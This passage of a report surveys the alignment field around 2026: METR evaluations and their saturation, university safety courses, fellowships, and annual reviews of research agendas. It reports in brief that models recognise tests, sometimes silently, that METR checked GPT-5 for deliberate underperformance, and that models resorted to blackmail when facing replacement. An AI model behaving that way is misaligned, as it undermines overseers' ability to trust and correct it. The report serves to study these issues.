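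Laws like these would need many more evaluators than exist. Kevin Frazier, a law professor who teaches some of the relevant skills, told Irwin that very few people can answer the technical and governance questions involved. Painter is more optimistic, and thinks clear rules would persuade company staff to move to organisations like METR. Both could be right, because a law would create demand at once and recruits would arrive later. Representative Sara Jacobs, who is working on another bill, wants the government to do some of the auditing in the meantime.

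### Tests that wear out

Evaluators have been calling for a "science of evals" since 2024, meaning accepted ways to show how far a test result can be trusted. The checks on the time horizon are a start. Fithian, for example, borrows item-response theory, which educational testers use to estimate question difficulty and student ability together. But better statistics can't make a test informative again once it has become too easy.

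Within about a year, METR's suite reached a state that Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, described as nearly saturated. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the test could hardly distinguish a model that can do most of a day's work from one that can do more than a week's. In May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Adding harder tasks takes a lot of skilled labour, because timing three experts on a 40-hour task takes 120 hours and produces a single data point.

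A different problem is that when a model recognises a test, its behaviour may not carry over to ordinary use. In tests from 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected 58 per cent of the time that it was being evaluated, compared with 22 per cent for the earlier Opus 4.1. Apollo had to overhaul its tests in response. A lower rate in a later model would be only mildly reassuring, because a model can recognise a test without saying so, as Opus 4.6 sometimes did.

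Evaluators have also had less time. Companies have sometimes allowed only a week for testing before release, which is the minimum METR needs just to estimate a model's time horizon. A rushed test is most likely to understate what a model can do, since evaluators have less time to find the scaffold that suits it.

Evaluators have responded in part by asking for deeper access. METR used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning for signs that the model was underperforming on purpose, and concluded that this was unlikely. Irwin reports that in October 2026 six METR staff were due to receive access similar to an employee's. Staff who stay inside a company can follow a model over months instead of fitting all their work into the week before release.

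Deeper access can come with tighter limits on what evaluators publish. In November, METR released an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, but much of the evidence was redacted. Naam says Anthropic insisted on removing the most compelling parts. Readers then have to trust METR's judgment on the part of the argument they would most want to check.

METR has also changed what it measures. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and others that require judgment. In one task, models designed new evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer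 scientist, welcomed the more creative tests but said much more work was needed. Tasks of this kind are harder for models to saturate, but the results depend on the grader's taste.

METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) compares two models by how quickly people work with them, without using a pass mark. Researchers randomly assigned people to work with either Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave everyone eight hours to make the same training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This kind of comparison can still work after models pass every task in a fixed suite, as long as the task leaves room for improvement. But it requires a fresh group of skilled people for each new model, and evaluators are already short of them.

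## University courses and training programmes

Limited training is part of the reason the field is short of experienced researchers. In 2022 people learned alignment almost entirely outside universities. By late 2026 at least a dozen universities and institutes had offered a course on AI safety or alignment, and the courses had come to cover many of the same topics. But nearly all were single electives, and fellowships run by nonprofits and AI companies still provided much of the research training.

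### Learning the subject in 2022 and 2026

In 2022, a typical newcomer read forum posts, joined a reading group, or signed up for AGI Safety Fundamentals, an online course in which small groups met weekly to discuss set readings. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that teaches AI safety, later ran it as AI Safety Fundamentals, which included an *Alignment Course*.

The Center for AI Safety released a free alternative that year, which Dan Hendrycks had spent eight months preparing. *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course* said that no earlier course had the lectures, readings and assignments of a university course, and that none set out to introduce safety research based on machine-learning experiments. It also said that most existing material was poorly suited to recruiting machine-learning researchers because it assumed readers were unusually open to the idea that AI threatens human survival,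 and many of these researchers were not.

Reading groups were still common in 2026. MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) is an eight-week group run by students at MIT, with no work outside the weekly meetings. It covers outer alignment (whether the goal used in training is the one the developers intended) and inner alignment (whether the model adopts that goal), then technical approaches and policy. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* has an expert lead every discussion and is aimed partly at students considering fellowships or graduate school.

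The biggest change was in the options open to newcomers. In 2021 Wentworth advised them to write online and apply for a small grant. In 2026 they could also take a course for credit, attend a programming bootcamp, or compete for a paid research place.

### Courses at universities

In *About This Course*, an instructor who taught a graduate class on alignment in early 2024 believed that it was the fifth time a major university had taught the subject as a regular course, and that all but one of the others had begun in the previous six months. One early example is the University of Utah's *CS 6960 Human-AI Alignment*, from autumn 2023. The instructor's count seems to be the only one, but courses have clearly spread since.

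Stanford's introductory course (2024) includes weekly quizzes, a project and peer review. Princeton's *COS 598A* (2025) is an advanced seminar built around debates, and Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025) is a graduate course built around experiments. In Europe, Oxford's *AI Safety and Alignment* (2025) lasted a week and the University of Tübingen's *AI Safety* (2026) a semester. The University of Hong Kong offers a course in its common core, the general curriculum for undergraduates. UC Berkeley's *AI Interpretability* (2026) is a reading group that a few students could take for credit.

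| University | Term | Level | Size or workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Autumn 2024 | Introductory | Two classes a week |
| Princeton | Spring 2025 | Advanced seminar | One class a week, of nearly three hours |
| Harvard | Autumn 2025, for the first time | Graduate | 65 to 69 students |
| Oxford | October 2025 | Foundations and current research | Five days |
| Berkeley | Spring 2026 | Graduate | Two credits |
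| Tübingen | Summer 2026 | Master's | Six credits |
| Hong Kong | First semester | General undergraduate | 132 hours, including private study |

Demand for Harvard's first AI safety course far exceeded the number of places. The head teaching fellow, Roy Rinberg, reports in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course* that 274 people filled in an interest form, about four for every student who took the course. MIT students could also apply because the two universities let students register for each other's classes, according to *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025) by the instructor, Boaz Barak.

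Berkeley has also taught a larger course, Understanding LLMs: Foundations and Safety (announced in *UC Berkeley course on LLMs and ML safety*), and its lectures are online. In spring 2026, a University of Chicago course on language models included classes on scalable oversight and sycophancy. If more universities teach alignment within broader courses, a count of dedicated alignment courses will miss many of the students who learn about it.

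A broad definition of safety overstates how much alignment is taught, as it does with papers. Stanford's safety centre lists ten courses on safe and trustworthy AI. Eight of them cover subjects such as robotics, navigation, feedback control and the validation of safety-critical systems. Engineering departments would teach most of these subjects even if nobody worried about misaligned AI.

### Three syllabuses compared

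The Stanford, Princeton and Harvard schedules are detailed enough to compare week by week. The table lists the weeks in which each course covered a topic, and a dash means the topic had no class of its own.

| Topic | Stanford, 2024 | Princeton, 2025 | Harvard, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human preferences | 2–3 | 3 | 2 |
| Attacks on models and robustness | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Interpretability | 5, 7 | 5 | 10 |
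| Governance and regulation | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| Scalable oversight | 11 | 4 | – |
| Evaluation and validation | 6 | 9 | – |
| Control, scheming and deception | – | 7 | 8 |
| Economic effects | – | 11 | 9 |
| Systems of several AI agents | – | 8 | – |
| AI that improves itself | – | – | 6 |

All three courses cover preference training, robustness, interpretability and governance. These are also large areas of published research, so the courses may be similar just because their teachers read the same conference papers. The content can differ even where the topics match. Princeton's class on monitoring and control included several control engineering papers on keeping robots and other autonomous systems within safe limits, while Harvard's class on scheming was about models that deceive the people who train them.

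The overlap in readings is much smaller. Princeton suggested more than 100, and Harvard's schedule lists about 35, but only four are on both lists:

- the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues on learning from human preferences
- OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions
- Anthropic's 2022 paper on Constitutional AI, which trains a model with feedback from another model that applies written principles
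- a paper by Langosco and colleagues on goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal

All four were at least two years old when the courses used them. Many of the other readings were newer. Of the 28 readings with a year on Harvard's schedule, 12 date from 2024 or 2025 and so were under two years old, and another five, from 2023, are borderline. Of the 42 readings in Princeton's second, third and fourth weeks, 11 date from 2024, 13 from 2023 and 18 from earlier.

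The age of the readings depends heavily on the topic. None of Princeton's nine readings on robustness is from before 2023, but 13 of the 18 on specifying rewards are. The literature on giving a system the wrong goal is therefore fairly settled, while attacks on models change as the models do. Interpretability readings can also date quickly. Princeton listed eight papers under sparse autoencoders in February 2025, and by December Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given the technique lower priority.

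Other courses support the idea of a small core. Utah's 2023 course covered goal misgeneralization, and Chicago's 2026 classes used papers on oversight and learned optimisation that Princeton had also suggested. But the core is mostly a set of problems, and teachers choose their own texts for them. Barak found some of his by posting *Call for suggestions* on a forum. Readers proposed METR's time-horizon paper and the AI 2027 forecast, and a teacher of another safety course offered items from their own syllabus.

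Some courses also define the subject differently. The early-2024 graduate course spent roughly its first half on idealised models of powerful AI, such as perfect planners, before turning to language models. The instructor ran seminars on robustness and interpretability, where a published literature existed, but lectured on topics whose main ideas were still scattered across the internet. The Harvard and Princeton schedules include almost none of the theoretical material, but there is some in the Fields Academy's *Mathematics for AI Safety*, a graduate course for 2026–27 shared by several Canadian universities. It covers decision theory, game theory and formal guarantees, and its suggested readings include Hendrycks' textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*. Students from this course and from Harvard's might struggle to read each other's papers.

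### Learning to do research

Harvard's course taught mainly by having students reproduce published work. Applicants had to reproduce a result on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task makes it misbehave more widely. For the midterm, students recreated one of five papers and made a small change, such as using a different model or dataset. The final project was either a longer exercise of the same kind or original research, presented as a short conference-style paper and a poster.

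Rinberg thought this suited the state of the field, because many safety papers amount to "we tried a thing and it worked", and universities are well placed to find out when such results don't hold. The format takes a lot of staff time but cost relatively little money. The course reimbursed up to about $500 per final project, and most students used much less.

Students rated the course 4.43 out of 5 on average in the official evaluation, compared with 3.99 for the department (Harvard, 2025), although only 35 answered that question. Some students wanted more technical depth and more encouragement to challenge contested claims.

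Princeton taught criticism more directly. In each debate, one student presented a paper, two defended it and two attacked it, as conference reviewers might. The critics had to say which experiments were missing, not just call the existing ones unconvincing. The rest of the class scored the paper before and after the debate. This exercise at least gives students a shared idea of what makes a good objection, whichever papers they read.

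### Company influence on courses

Many of the people who teach these courses work at AI companies. Eight of the ten guest lecturers named on Harvard's schedule were from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and Barak also works at OpenAI, which he disclosed as a potential conflict of interest. Some of them taught at more than one university. Barak gave a guest lecture at Princeton, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic spoke at Princeton and Harvard, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind spoke at Harvard and Oxford. The AI company Thinking Machines provided a tool that students in UC San Diego's *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI (Fall 2025)* used to train models.

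One reader of Rinberg's post worried that courses close to OpenAI would pass over the danger of AI that improves itself, which OpenAI has said it wants to develop. Harvard's course gave the topic a full week, but most of the listed readings are about how fast self-improvement might go, and hardly any are about whether companies should attempt it. Another reader was more troubled by the hiring practices of computer science departments than by OpenAI's involvement, and thought those practices left few strongly safety-minded people in a position to teach. Both concerns are reasonable, though a course with no one from the companies would give students a poorer account of how the most capable models are trained.

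### Electives, degrees and professorships

An elective is a weak sign that a field has become a discipline, because it may need little more than one willing teacher. A postdoctoral fellow created Stanford's introductory course, according to Stanford's *Max Lamparth* page. A degree is a stronger sign, since a department has to agree on what every graduate should know. A university that starts a doctoral programme commits money and supervisors for years, and a named professorship can continue after its holder leaves.

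Nobody appears to have counted the degrees, doctoral programmes or professorships in alignment. None of the courses described here is presented as part of an alignment degree. Alignment researchers often hold general posts rather than posts in alignment. For example, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, whose laboratory was on Larsen and Lifland's 2022 map, is an associate professor of electrical engineering and computer science at MIT, according to his web page. General posts give alignment researchers colleagues in other fields and a secure place if funders lose interest. But when such a professor leaves, the department has no obligation to hire another alignment researcher.

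Scott Niekum taught UMass Amherst's *CS 690S* (2026), on AI alignment, in the spring, and the university scheduled it again for the autumn, which is a modest sign that the course may last. Outside money may help other universities start courses. In a comment on Rinberg's post, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, the field's largest donor, invited faculty and graduate students to run their own versions of the Harvard seminar and said the foundation might help with administrative costs. The foundation also funds fellowships that compete with university courses.

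### How the fellowships work

A fellowship places a newcomer with an experienced researcher for a few months. The best known is MATS. Applicants to its Summer 2026 programme filled in a general form, then completed interviews, coding tests, work tests or writing samples, depending on the mentor. Those accepted worked full-time for 10 to 12 weeks, and some received an extension of six months or more. Mentors come from frontier developers, nonprofits, universities and the British institute (MATS, 2025).

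Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, lists the terms of several programmes.

| Programme | Length | Pay or support | Main activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA, London | 4–5 weeks | Travel, housing and meals | Technical bootcamp for engineers |
| ERA, Cambridge | 10 weeks | Stipend and expenses | Mentored research on safety and governance |
| MATS, Berkeley and London | 12 weeks | $1,250 a week, plus $2,000 a week in computing | Research with a mentor |
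| LASR Labs, London | 13 weeks | £15,000 | Small-team project, taken through to publication |
| Astra, Berkeley | 5 months | $8,400 a month | Moving into safety work or founding an organisation |
| MATS Residency | 6–24 months | $155,000–$285,000 a year | Independent research |

Two other programmes serve different kinds of newcomer. SPAR matches people with mentors for projects that mostly end in papers, according to its *Research program for AI risks*. Pivotal offers at least nine weeks of full-time research in London, and its fellows have ranged from an 18-year-old undergraduate to an engineer with 20 years' experience, according to *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London*.

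AI companies also run fellowships, and fellows at the best-resourced programmes have produced prominent results while learning to do research. One group of Anthropic fellows found that models from several companies would resort to harmful behaviour, including blackmail, when they faced replacement. Another group found that one model can pass on a trait to another through unrelated data. In Anthropic's example, a model with a preference for owls generated lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists acquired the same preference.

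Training programmes reject most applicants. Larkin cites a May 2026 estimate that selective full-time programmes accept 3 to 10 per cent of applicants and part-time remote ones about 20 per cent, though many fellowships accepted a smaller share. Anthropic's programme accepted about 1.6 per cent of more than 2,000 applicants, or a little over 30 people.

Most programmes in Larkin's directory say that applicants need no doctorate or earlier machine-learning papers, but people who have already done research may still have an advantage. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025) is a first-person account by one applicant, whose references came from a manager who had supervised their work on attacking models and a professor with whom they had written a first-author paper. MATS similarly found that publication record was still an obstacle for over 60 per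 cent of scholars finishing its winter 2023–24 programme. Papers now seem to matter more, and forum posts less, than they did in 2021.

### Cohorts and careers

Growth in training places is hard to measure because there is no consistent data on cohort sizes from 2022 to 2026, but the programmes have continued. ARENA held its ninth bootcamp in October 2026, Pivotal has recruited for a seventh cohort, and MATS runs twice a year.

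Programmes often name alumni who joined Anthropic, Google DeepMind or the British institute, or who founded organisations. These examples don't show how many alumni left the field. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* contains data on more than 600 alumni, including over 200 from MATS, but leaves it to others to find out what share still work in AI safety after one, two or three years.

Many fellows probably don't move straight into technical jobs at safety organisations. If even a third of the graduates expected in 2026 did so, they would outnumber all the technical staff on McAleese's 2025 list. Others presumably work on policy, return to their studies, take another fellowship, or find jobs at universities and companies the list doesn't cover.

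### The themes of fellowship projects

Fellowships also influence which problems the next researchers know how to work on. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026), Pranjal Garg collected the projects and mentor streams that MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp had listed publicly. He regards each project as a bet on a line of research, and he labelled them by theme, such as mechanistic interpretability, to see where the field was investing in new researchers. While applying for fellowships, he had noticed that mentor pages were a good way to learn what senior researchers wanted done.

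A list of projects shows what mentors offered, which may differ from what fellows chose or finished. Projects also have to fit into a few months, so the lists probably favour topics where a newcomer can run an experiment quickly, such as interpretability on small open models, over theory that takes years to learn, regardless of each topic's importance. The labels depend on where one person drew the boundaries between themes, a problem that also affects counts of conference papers. The four programmes are still a useful sample, but they leave out the company fellowships, whose projects have access to better models and more computing power.

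### Whether training will move into universities

Universities could plausibly take over the introductory stage of alignment training. The Harvard course and the ARENA bootcamp both teach practical skills with language models and publish their materials, so other universities can easily copy them. A student who has reproduced several safety papers for credit has less need for a separate bootcamp. The campuses that host the older reading groups now also offer related courses for credit.

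Mentored research is less likely to move into universities. Many senior researchers work at companies, nonprofits and government institutes, and a fellowship can have a newcomer working with them within months. A doctorate takes years, which is a long time for someone who expects AI to change the field before they graduate. Universities also can't easily offer access to unreleased models.

Training outside universities appears to be expanding to later career stages, where employers have had the most trouble finding people. Among the newest programmes, the MATS Residency will take up to 30 people a year for as long as two years, at salaries far above a fellow's stipend, and Anthropic has started a residency for established technical leaders. Both resemble postdoctoral posts more than introductory courses.

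Medicine may be the best comparison. Medical students learn the basics at university but finish their training in hospitals, because the patients and experienced doctors are there. Alignment could settle into a similar division, with universities teaching the basics and fellowships providing supervised practice. But medical schools and hospitals have agreed on what a new doctor must know, while no alignment fellowship can yet assume that its applicants have taken the same course. Each fellowship therefore has to assess them with its own forms, tests and interviews.

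## What the annual reviews of research agendas show

The fullest lists of current alignment research come from a series of "shallow reviews" that Gavin Leech of Arb Research began in 2023. Each edition describes the field's research agendas, or lines of work with a shared aim or method, so comparing the editions shows how long agendas last. A little under a fifth of the agendas disappeared between 2023 and 2024, and about the same share between 2024 and 2025. Others merged or changed their names, often because the reviewers had reorganised the list.

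### How the reviewers made the lists

In *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* (2023), Leech complained that the field had "nearly no ratchet, no common knowledge of what everyone is doing and why". He meant that researchers struggled to build on earlier work because nobody kept track of what others had abandoned or renamed. When he joined the field five years earlier, people had warned him that it was pre-paradigmatic, and he thought they were right because the live agendas had since "changed completely".

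The next two editions, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* and *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, had more authors and were based on far wider searches. Stephen McAleese, who also made the best-known headcounts of the field, co-wrote the 2024 edition.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per entry | Not given | About 1 hour | About 2 hours |
| Starting point | Public documents, correspondence and Leech's own knowledge | The 2023 list, arXiv, AI conferences and the Alignment Forum | The 2024 list and more than 3,000 collected links |
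| Rule for inclusion | Leech had heard of it and at least one person had worked on it recently | It seemed relevant to the reviewers | Public technical work from the past year on advanced AI |
| Links in the review | About 200 | About 300 | About 800 |

For the 2025 edition, the team collected every arXiv paper with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, all the papers of about 120 safety researchers, and a year of posts from two web forums. Language models filtered the links and sorted them into agendas. The models missed relevant work, so the team also went through the links by hand, according to the website's *Methodology* page. Ten friends read the draft, and the team asked 50 researchers to check the parts they knew best.

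Each edition has a "graveyard" for agendas known to be inactive. In the two later editions, the reviewers also kept a separate list of agendas that had produced nothing public that year, and in 2025 they checked with people involved in most of these before moving them. The 2025 graveyard lists only the "science of evals" and about half of FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory. Including the science of evals looks premature, since statisticians were still working in 2026 on how far to trust METR's time horizon.

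No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December. After the 2025 edition came out, one of the reviewers said the team was thinking of replacing the annual review with a continuously updated one. The reviewers estimated that the field was growing by about 20 per cent a year, and expected that compiling the list by hand would eventually stop making sense.

### Three sets of categories

The reviewers changed their top-level categories each year. The table shows where each kind of work appeared.

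| Kind of work | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Understand existing models | Understand existing models | Evals |
| Interpretability | Understand existing models | Understand existing models | White-box safety |
| Training and controlling models | Control the thing | Control the thing | Black-box safety |
| Systems designed to be safe from the start | Theory | Safety by design; Control the thing | Safety by construction |
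| Using AI to align AI | Make AI solve it | Make AI solve it | Make AI solve it |
| Theory of agents and goals | Theory | Theory | Theory |
| Interactions among several AI systems or groups of people | Mostly Theory | Mostly Theory | Multi-agent first |
| Organisations with several agendas | Labs with miscellaneous efforts | Miscellaneous | Labs |

In 2023 and 2024, the reviewers mainly separated work on understanding a model from work on controlling it. In 2025 they divided most of the work by whether researchers look inside the model (white-box) or only at its behaviour (black-box). They also gave evaluation its own heading because it had become so large, and added one for multi-agent work. These changes fit other evidence that evaluation and interpretability had become subfields with their own specialists.

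Only the categories "Theory" and "Make AI solve it" kept their names throughout. The reviewers moved work on mathematical guarantees about what AI systems can do from theory in 2023 to control in 2024 and safety by construction in 2025, although its aim hardly changed.

Interpretability tools also span several categories. Activation engineering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal activations, was listed in 2023 both as a way to understand models and as a way to control them. It was listed under control in 2024 and under white-box safety in 2025. The reviewers admitted that the white-box section was not "very conceptually clean". In 2024 they had noticed that much of the most interesting work was under "Miscellaneous", and wondered whether the problem was their categories or the whole idea of sorting research into a tree.

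A settled field usually has a standard division into subfields, which textbooks and conferences repeat. Alignment now has more widely recognised subfields than in 2022, but the small group that reviewed the field three years in a row did not find a division it wanted to keep. The 2025 team described its taxonomy as specific to that year.

### Counting turnover

Agenda turnover is the share of agendas that are gone, merged or inactive in the next review. Measuring it requires matching each agenda with its successor by comparing their summaries, researchers and papers. The table covers the 49 agendas in the 2023 edition and the 47 in the 2024 edition, excluding organisations that the reviewers listed separately. "Gone" includes agendas that the reviewers had moved to the graveyard or to the list of agendas without public output.

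| | 2023 to 2024 | 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Agendas in the earlier edition | 49 | 47 |
| Continued under the same or a very similar name | 28 | 16 |
| Renamed | 8 | 8 |
| Merged into another agenda or entry | 4 | 15 |
| Gone | 9 | 8 |
| **Turnover (merged or gone)** | **27%** | **49%** |
| Gone only | 18% | 17% |
| New entries in the later edition | 11 | 41 |

Turnover nearly doubled. The whole increase comes from mergers, and most of those seem to reflect a change in how the reviewers sorted the work, so it is weak evidence that the field was failing to settle. Many entries in 2024 described one group's or one person's project, but in 2025 the reviewers made their agendas "less charisma-based and more about solution type". Two groups that study game theory for AI, the Center on Long-Term Risk and a laboratory called FOCAL, lost their separate entries and became part of a broader agenda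 on theory for aligning multiple AIs. Dovetail Research, a small group that studies the mathematics of agents, became part of agent foundations, though the researchers in these groups had not necessarily changed what they were doing.

Some mergers did reflect changes in the research. The 2023 edition had separate entries for the Open Agency Architecture and provably safe systems, two plans for letting an AI act only when a formal proof shows that the action is safe. Leech wrote that he hoped they would merge. By 2024 supporters of both had combined their ideas under the name "guaranteed safe AI".

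The share of agendas that disappeared, which is a better measure of how quickly researchers abandon their work, barely changed. Two comparisons are too few to show a trend, but they give no sign that agendas had started to last longer.

The agendas that disappeared were mostly tiny. Nine vanished between 2023 and 2024, and the five with staff estimates had a total of 13 FTEs. That was about 4 per cent of the roughly 355 FTEs across all agendas with estimates, excluding the routine training of models at AI companies. One of the five was a mathematical account of disempowerment, and another was a single researcher's work on predictions that influence the events they predict. The agendas that disappeared in 2025 were also small, with the possible exception of the Saxe laboratory, which had 10 to 50 FTEs. It studies how networks learn, and only part of its work concerned safety.

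An idea can also come back after its agenda disappears. In 2023 Anthropic had an agenda for training models to write out their actual reasoning, so that overseers could read it and catch deception. The 2024 edition listed no such agenda for Anthropic, and the nearest equivalent was a one-person project elsewhere. Then AI companies released models that reason at length in words before they answer. By 2025 "chain of thought monitoring" had 17 outputs, an estimated 10 to 100 FTEs, and funding from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The new models had made the idea practical, which supports Wentworth's view that some of the field's instability came from studying technology that didn't yet exist.

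Over the two years, 19 of the 49 agendas from 2023 kept their own entries, 14 merged into others, and 16 disappeared. Leech said he would check again in 2028 whether all the agendas had changed, and guessed that "a couple" would still be around. If 18 per cent of the remaining agendas disappear each year, about 18 of the original 49 will survive until then in some form. That would still be a large change, but a less complete one than Leech describes between 2018 and 2023.

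These counts involve judgment. For example, Simplex, a group that studies the structures a network uses to predict its input, provided much of the work in a new agenda on the geometry of representations. The table counts this as a merger, but it could also be counted as a change of name. If five of the 15 mergers in 2025 were counted as changes of name, turnover would be 38 per cent instead of 49. The number of agendas that disappeared depends less on such choices.

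Most of the 41 new entries in 2025 are not new research either. Ten come from splitting evaluation into narrower topics. Unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, went from a cross-reference in 2024 to an entry with 18 outputs in 2025. Emergent misalignment, the effect that applicants to Harvard's safety course had to reproduce, is a clearer case of a new agenda. It had 17 outputs in its first year, so researchers can evidently take up a new finding very quickly.

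### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders break a model's activations into readable features. In 2023, Leech listed early results from them under "ambitious" mechanistic interpretability, which he estimated at about 80 FTEs. In 2024 they became a separate agenda, with 10 to 50 FTEs and 17 listed outputs. In 2025 the agenda, renamed "sparse coding", had 50 to 100 FTEs and 44 outputs, more outputs than any other agenda except red-teaming.

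The number of outputs on the method rose 2.6-fold in the same year that Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave it lower priority. But the number of links in the whole review rose about 2.7-fold, so the method's share of the list hardly changed. Red-teaming outputs increased at about the same rate, from 21 to 57.

The 44 outputs also include much of the case against the method. One paper reports that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features, which makes it harder to believe that the features are the model's own. Another argues that autoencoders do not find a standard set of basic units. A count of papers can't distinguish an agenda that is succeeding from one whose members are finding out why it doesn't work. The count also lags behind changes of opinion, because papers published in 2025 often began as projects the year before. Pragmatic interpretability, which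 Google DeepMind's team turned to instead, had three outputs in 2025.

### OpenAI's Superalignment plan

In 2023 Leech estimated that OpenAI's Superalignment agenda had about 30 full-time-equivalent staff and computing power worth roughly $100 million. No other agenda in the review had comparable resources for long-term alignment research.

OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, but the reviewers kept the agenda in that year's list. They renamed it "automated alignment research" and left Leech's summary of its goal unchanged. They estimated 10 to 50 FTEs and listed a single output. A reader objected that the team was gone and that OpenAI no longer seemed to be trying to build an automated alignment researcher. One of the reviewers answered that people elsewhere were continuing the agenda. Both points were reasonable. Agendas are hard to count because others can continue one after the team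 that made it famous is gone, but an agenda with no team or budget may exist only on paper.

By 2025, the work in Superalignment's plan was split across separate entries, and the reviewers noted that OpenAI had no named successor to the team. Work on automating alignment research appeared in a mixed group of 12 outputs about using existing models to align others. The team's best-known experiments, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one, had their own entry. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025) lists four outputs and 2 to 20 FTEs. Of the eight researchers named in the 2024 entry, only Nora Belrose was still named in 2025.

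The table counts the agenda as renamed in 2024 and merged in 2025, so it never appears as gone. This is technically right but hides the loss of most of the agenda's money and original people. Turnover figures can therefore understate how much an agenda has lost.

### The Learning-Theoretic Agenda

Vanessa Kosoy's Learning-Theoretic Agenda barely changed over the same period. Kosoy is trying to build a mathematical theory of agents that covers both humans and AI systems. She wants to use it to define what it means for an AI to be aligned with a person, and could then work out what kind of training would produce such an AI. Much of the work uses infra-Bayesianism, an extension of probability theory for agents that cannot describe every possibility in their environment.

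The reviewers estimated that the agenda had two full-time equivalents working on it in 2023 and three in each of the next two years. They listed six outputs in 2025, including results on how well an agent can learn to make decisions when part of its environment is unpredictable. In 2023 the agenda's funding came from MIRI, MATS and two charitable funders. By 2025 the reviewers also listed Britain's AI Security Institute and ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research.

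A project with so few people can survive as long as its founder wants to continue it and has funding. Another theoretical agenda from 2023, question-answer counterfactual intervals (QACI), had similar ambitions and more than $438,000 in funding. It tried to define a goal entirely in formal mathematics, so that the AI would not need to interpret human concepts. QACI had one listed output in 2024 and was not listed in 2025.

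An agenda's survival is also weak evidence of progress. All three editions list only one critic of Kosoy's agenda, Matolcsi. Either few other people had examined the work closely enough to criticise it in public, or the reviewers had missed them. By contrast, sparse autoencoders drew new criticism every year, which changed what large teams did. In a field that reliably kept good ideas and discarded bad ones, a long-lived agenda would either win over other researchers or lose its support, and Kosoy's had done neither.

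### Where effort concentrates

The 2025 edition lists 772 outputs under 74 agendas, or about ten each. Outputs include papers, forum posts and software, and one output can appear under several agendas. Three sections on the review's website make up 79 per cent of the total. *Black-box safety (understand and control current model behaviour)* has 222 outputs in 25 agendas, *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)* has 202 in 14, and the evaluation section has 183 in 12. *Theory* has 65 outputs in nine agendas, and the multi-agent section has 62 in six. The section on using AI to align AI has 25 outputs, and the one on systems designed to be safe from the start has only 13.

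The next table gives a selection of agendas, with the reviewers' estimates of how many people work on them.

| Agenda | Outputs in 2025 | Estimated FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 57 | 100+ |
| Sparse coding | 44 | 50–100 |
| Capability evaluations | 34 | 100+ |
| Reverse engineering of models | 33 | 100–200 |
| Control | 22 | 5–50 |
| Unlearning | 18 | 10–50 |
| Agent foundations | 10 | No estimate |
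| Natural abstractions (whether different minds form the same concepts) | 10 | 1–10 |
| Safeguards (filters and monitors around a model in use) | 6 | 100+ |
| Scientist AI (a system that predicts but does not act) | 2 | 1–10 |

The top four agendas produced more than a fifth of the outputs. All four involve experiments on existing models, in which a researcher with modest computing power can get a result within months. Conference papers are similarly concentrated on interpretability and attacks. The theory agendas are much smaller, and the eight with staff estimates total between 14 and 73 full-time equivalents.

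The number of outputs is a poor guide to how many people work on an agenda. Safeguards had at least 100 FTEs and six outputs, while natural abstractions had ten outputs from no more than ten FTEs. People who build safeguards at AI companies spend most of their time on a product and have good reason not to tell attackers how it works. Theorists often publish their thinking as forum posts, and each post counts as one output, the same as a year-long experiment.

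The staff estimates are also unreliable, because the ranges are wide and many people work on more than one agenda. The low ends of the ranges add up to about 1,140 FTEs, nearly twice the 604 technical FTEs that McAleese counted at safety organisations in the same year. That sum leaves out "iterative alignment", the reviewers' name for ordinary training of models on feedback. They put it at about 1,000 FTEs in 2023, over 1,000 in 2024, and over 500 "in some sense" in 2025. The fall must come from a change in who was counted, since AI companies surely did not halve this work while they were expanding.

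If iterative alignment belongs to the field, it is by far the largest agenda, and most alignment researchers are company engineers who improve products. Otherwise, interpretability and evaluation are the largest. In 2024 the reviewers called iterative alignment a "non-agenda" because the people who do it share techniques but not a plan. They listed the optimistic assumptions it seems to depend on, for example that alignment is easier to achieve than dangerous capabilities, and that models will not learn to deceive before anyone notices. Many of the engineers may never have considered these assumptions.

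### Errors and omissions

Soon after the 2025 edition appeared, a reader from AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, reported serious mistakes in the entry about its work. The entry listed three outputs under nonexistent titles, although the links led to real papers. It also listed a critique called "The 'Alignment Bonus' is a Dangerous Mirage", whose web address was an obvious placeholder. The reader suspected that a language model had made them up. The reviewers, who say they wrote the review themselves and used language models only for limited tasks, replaced the titles with real ones.

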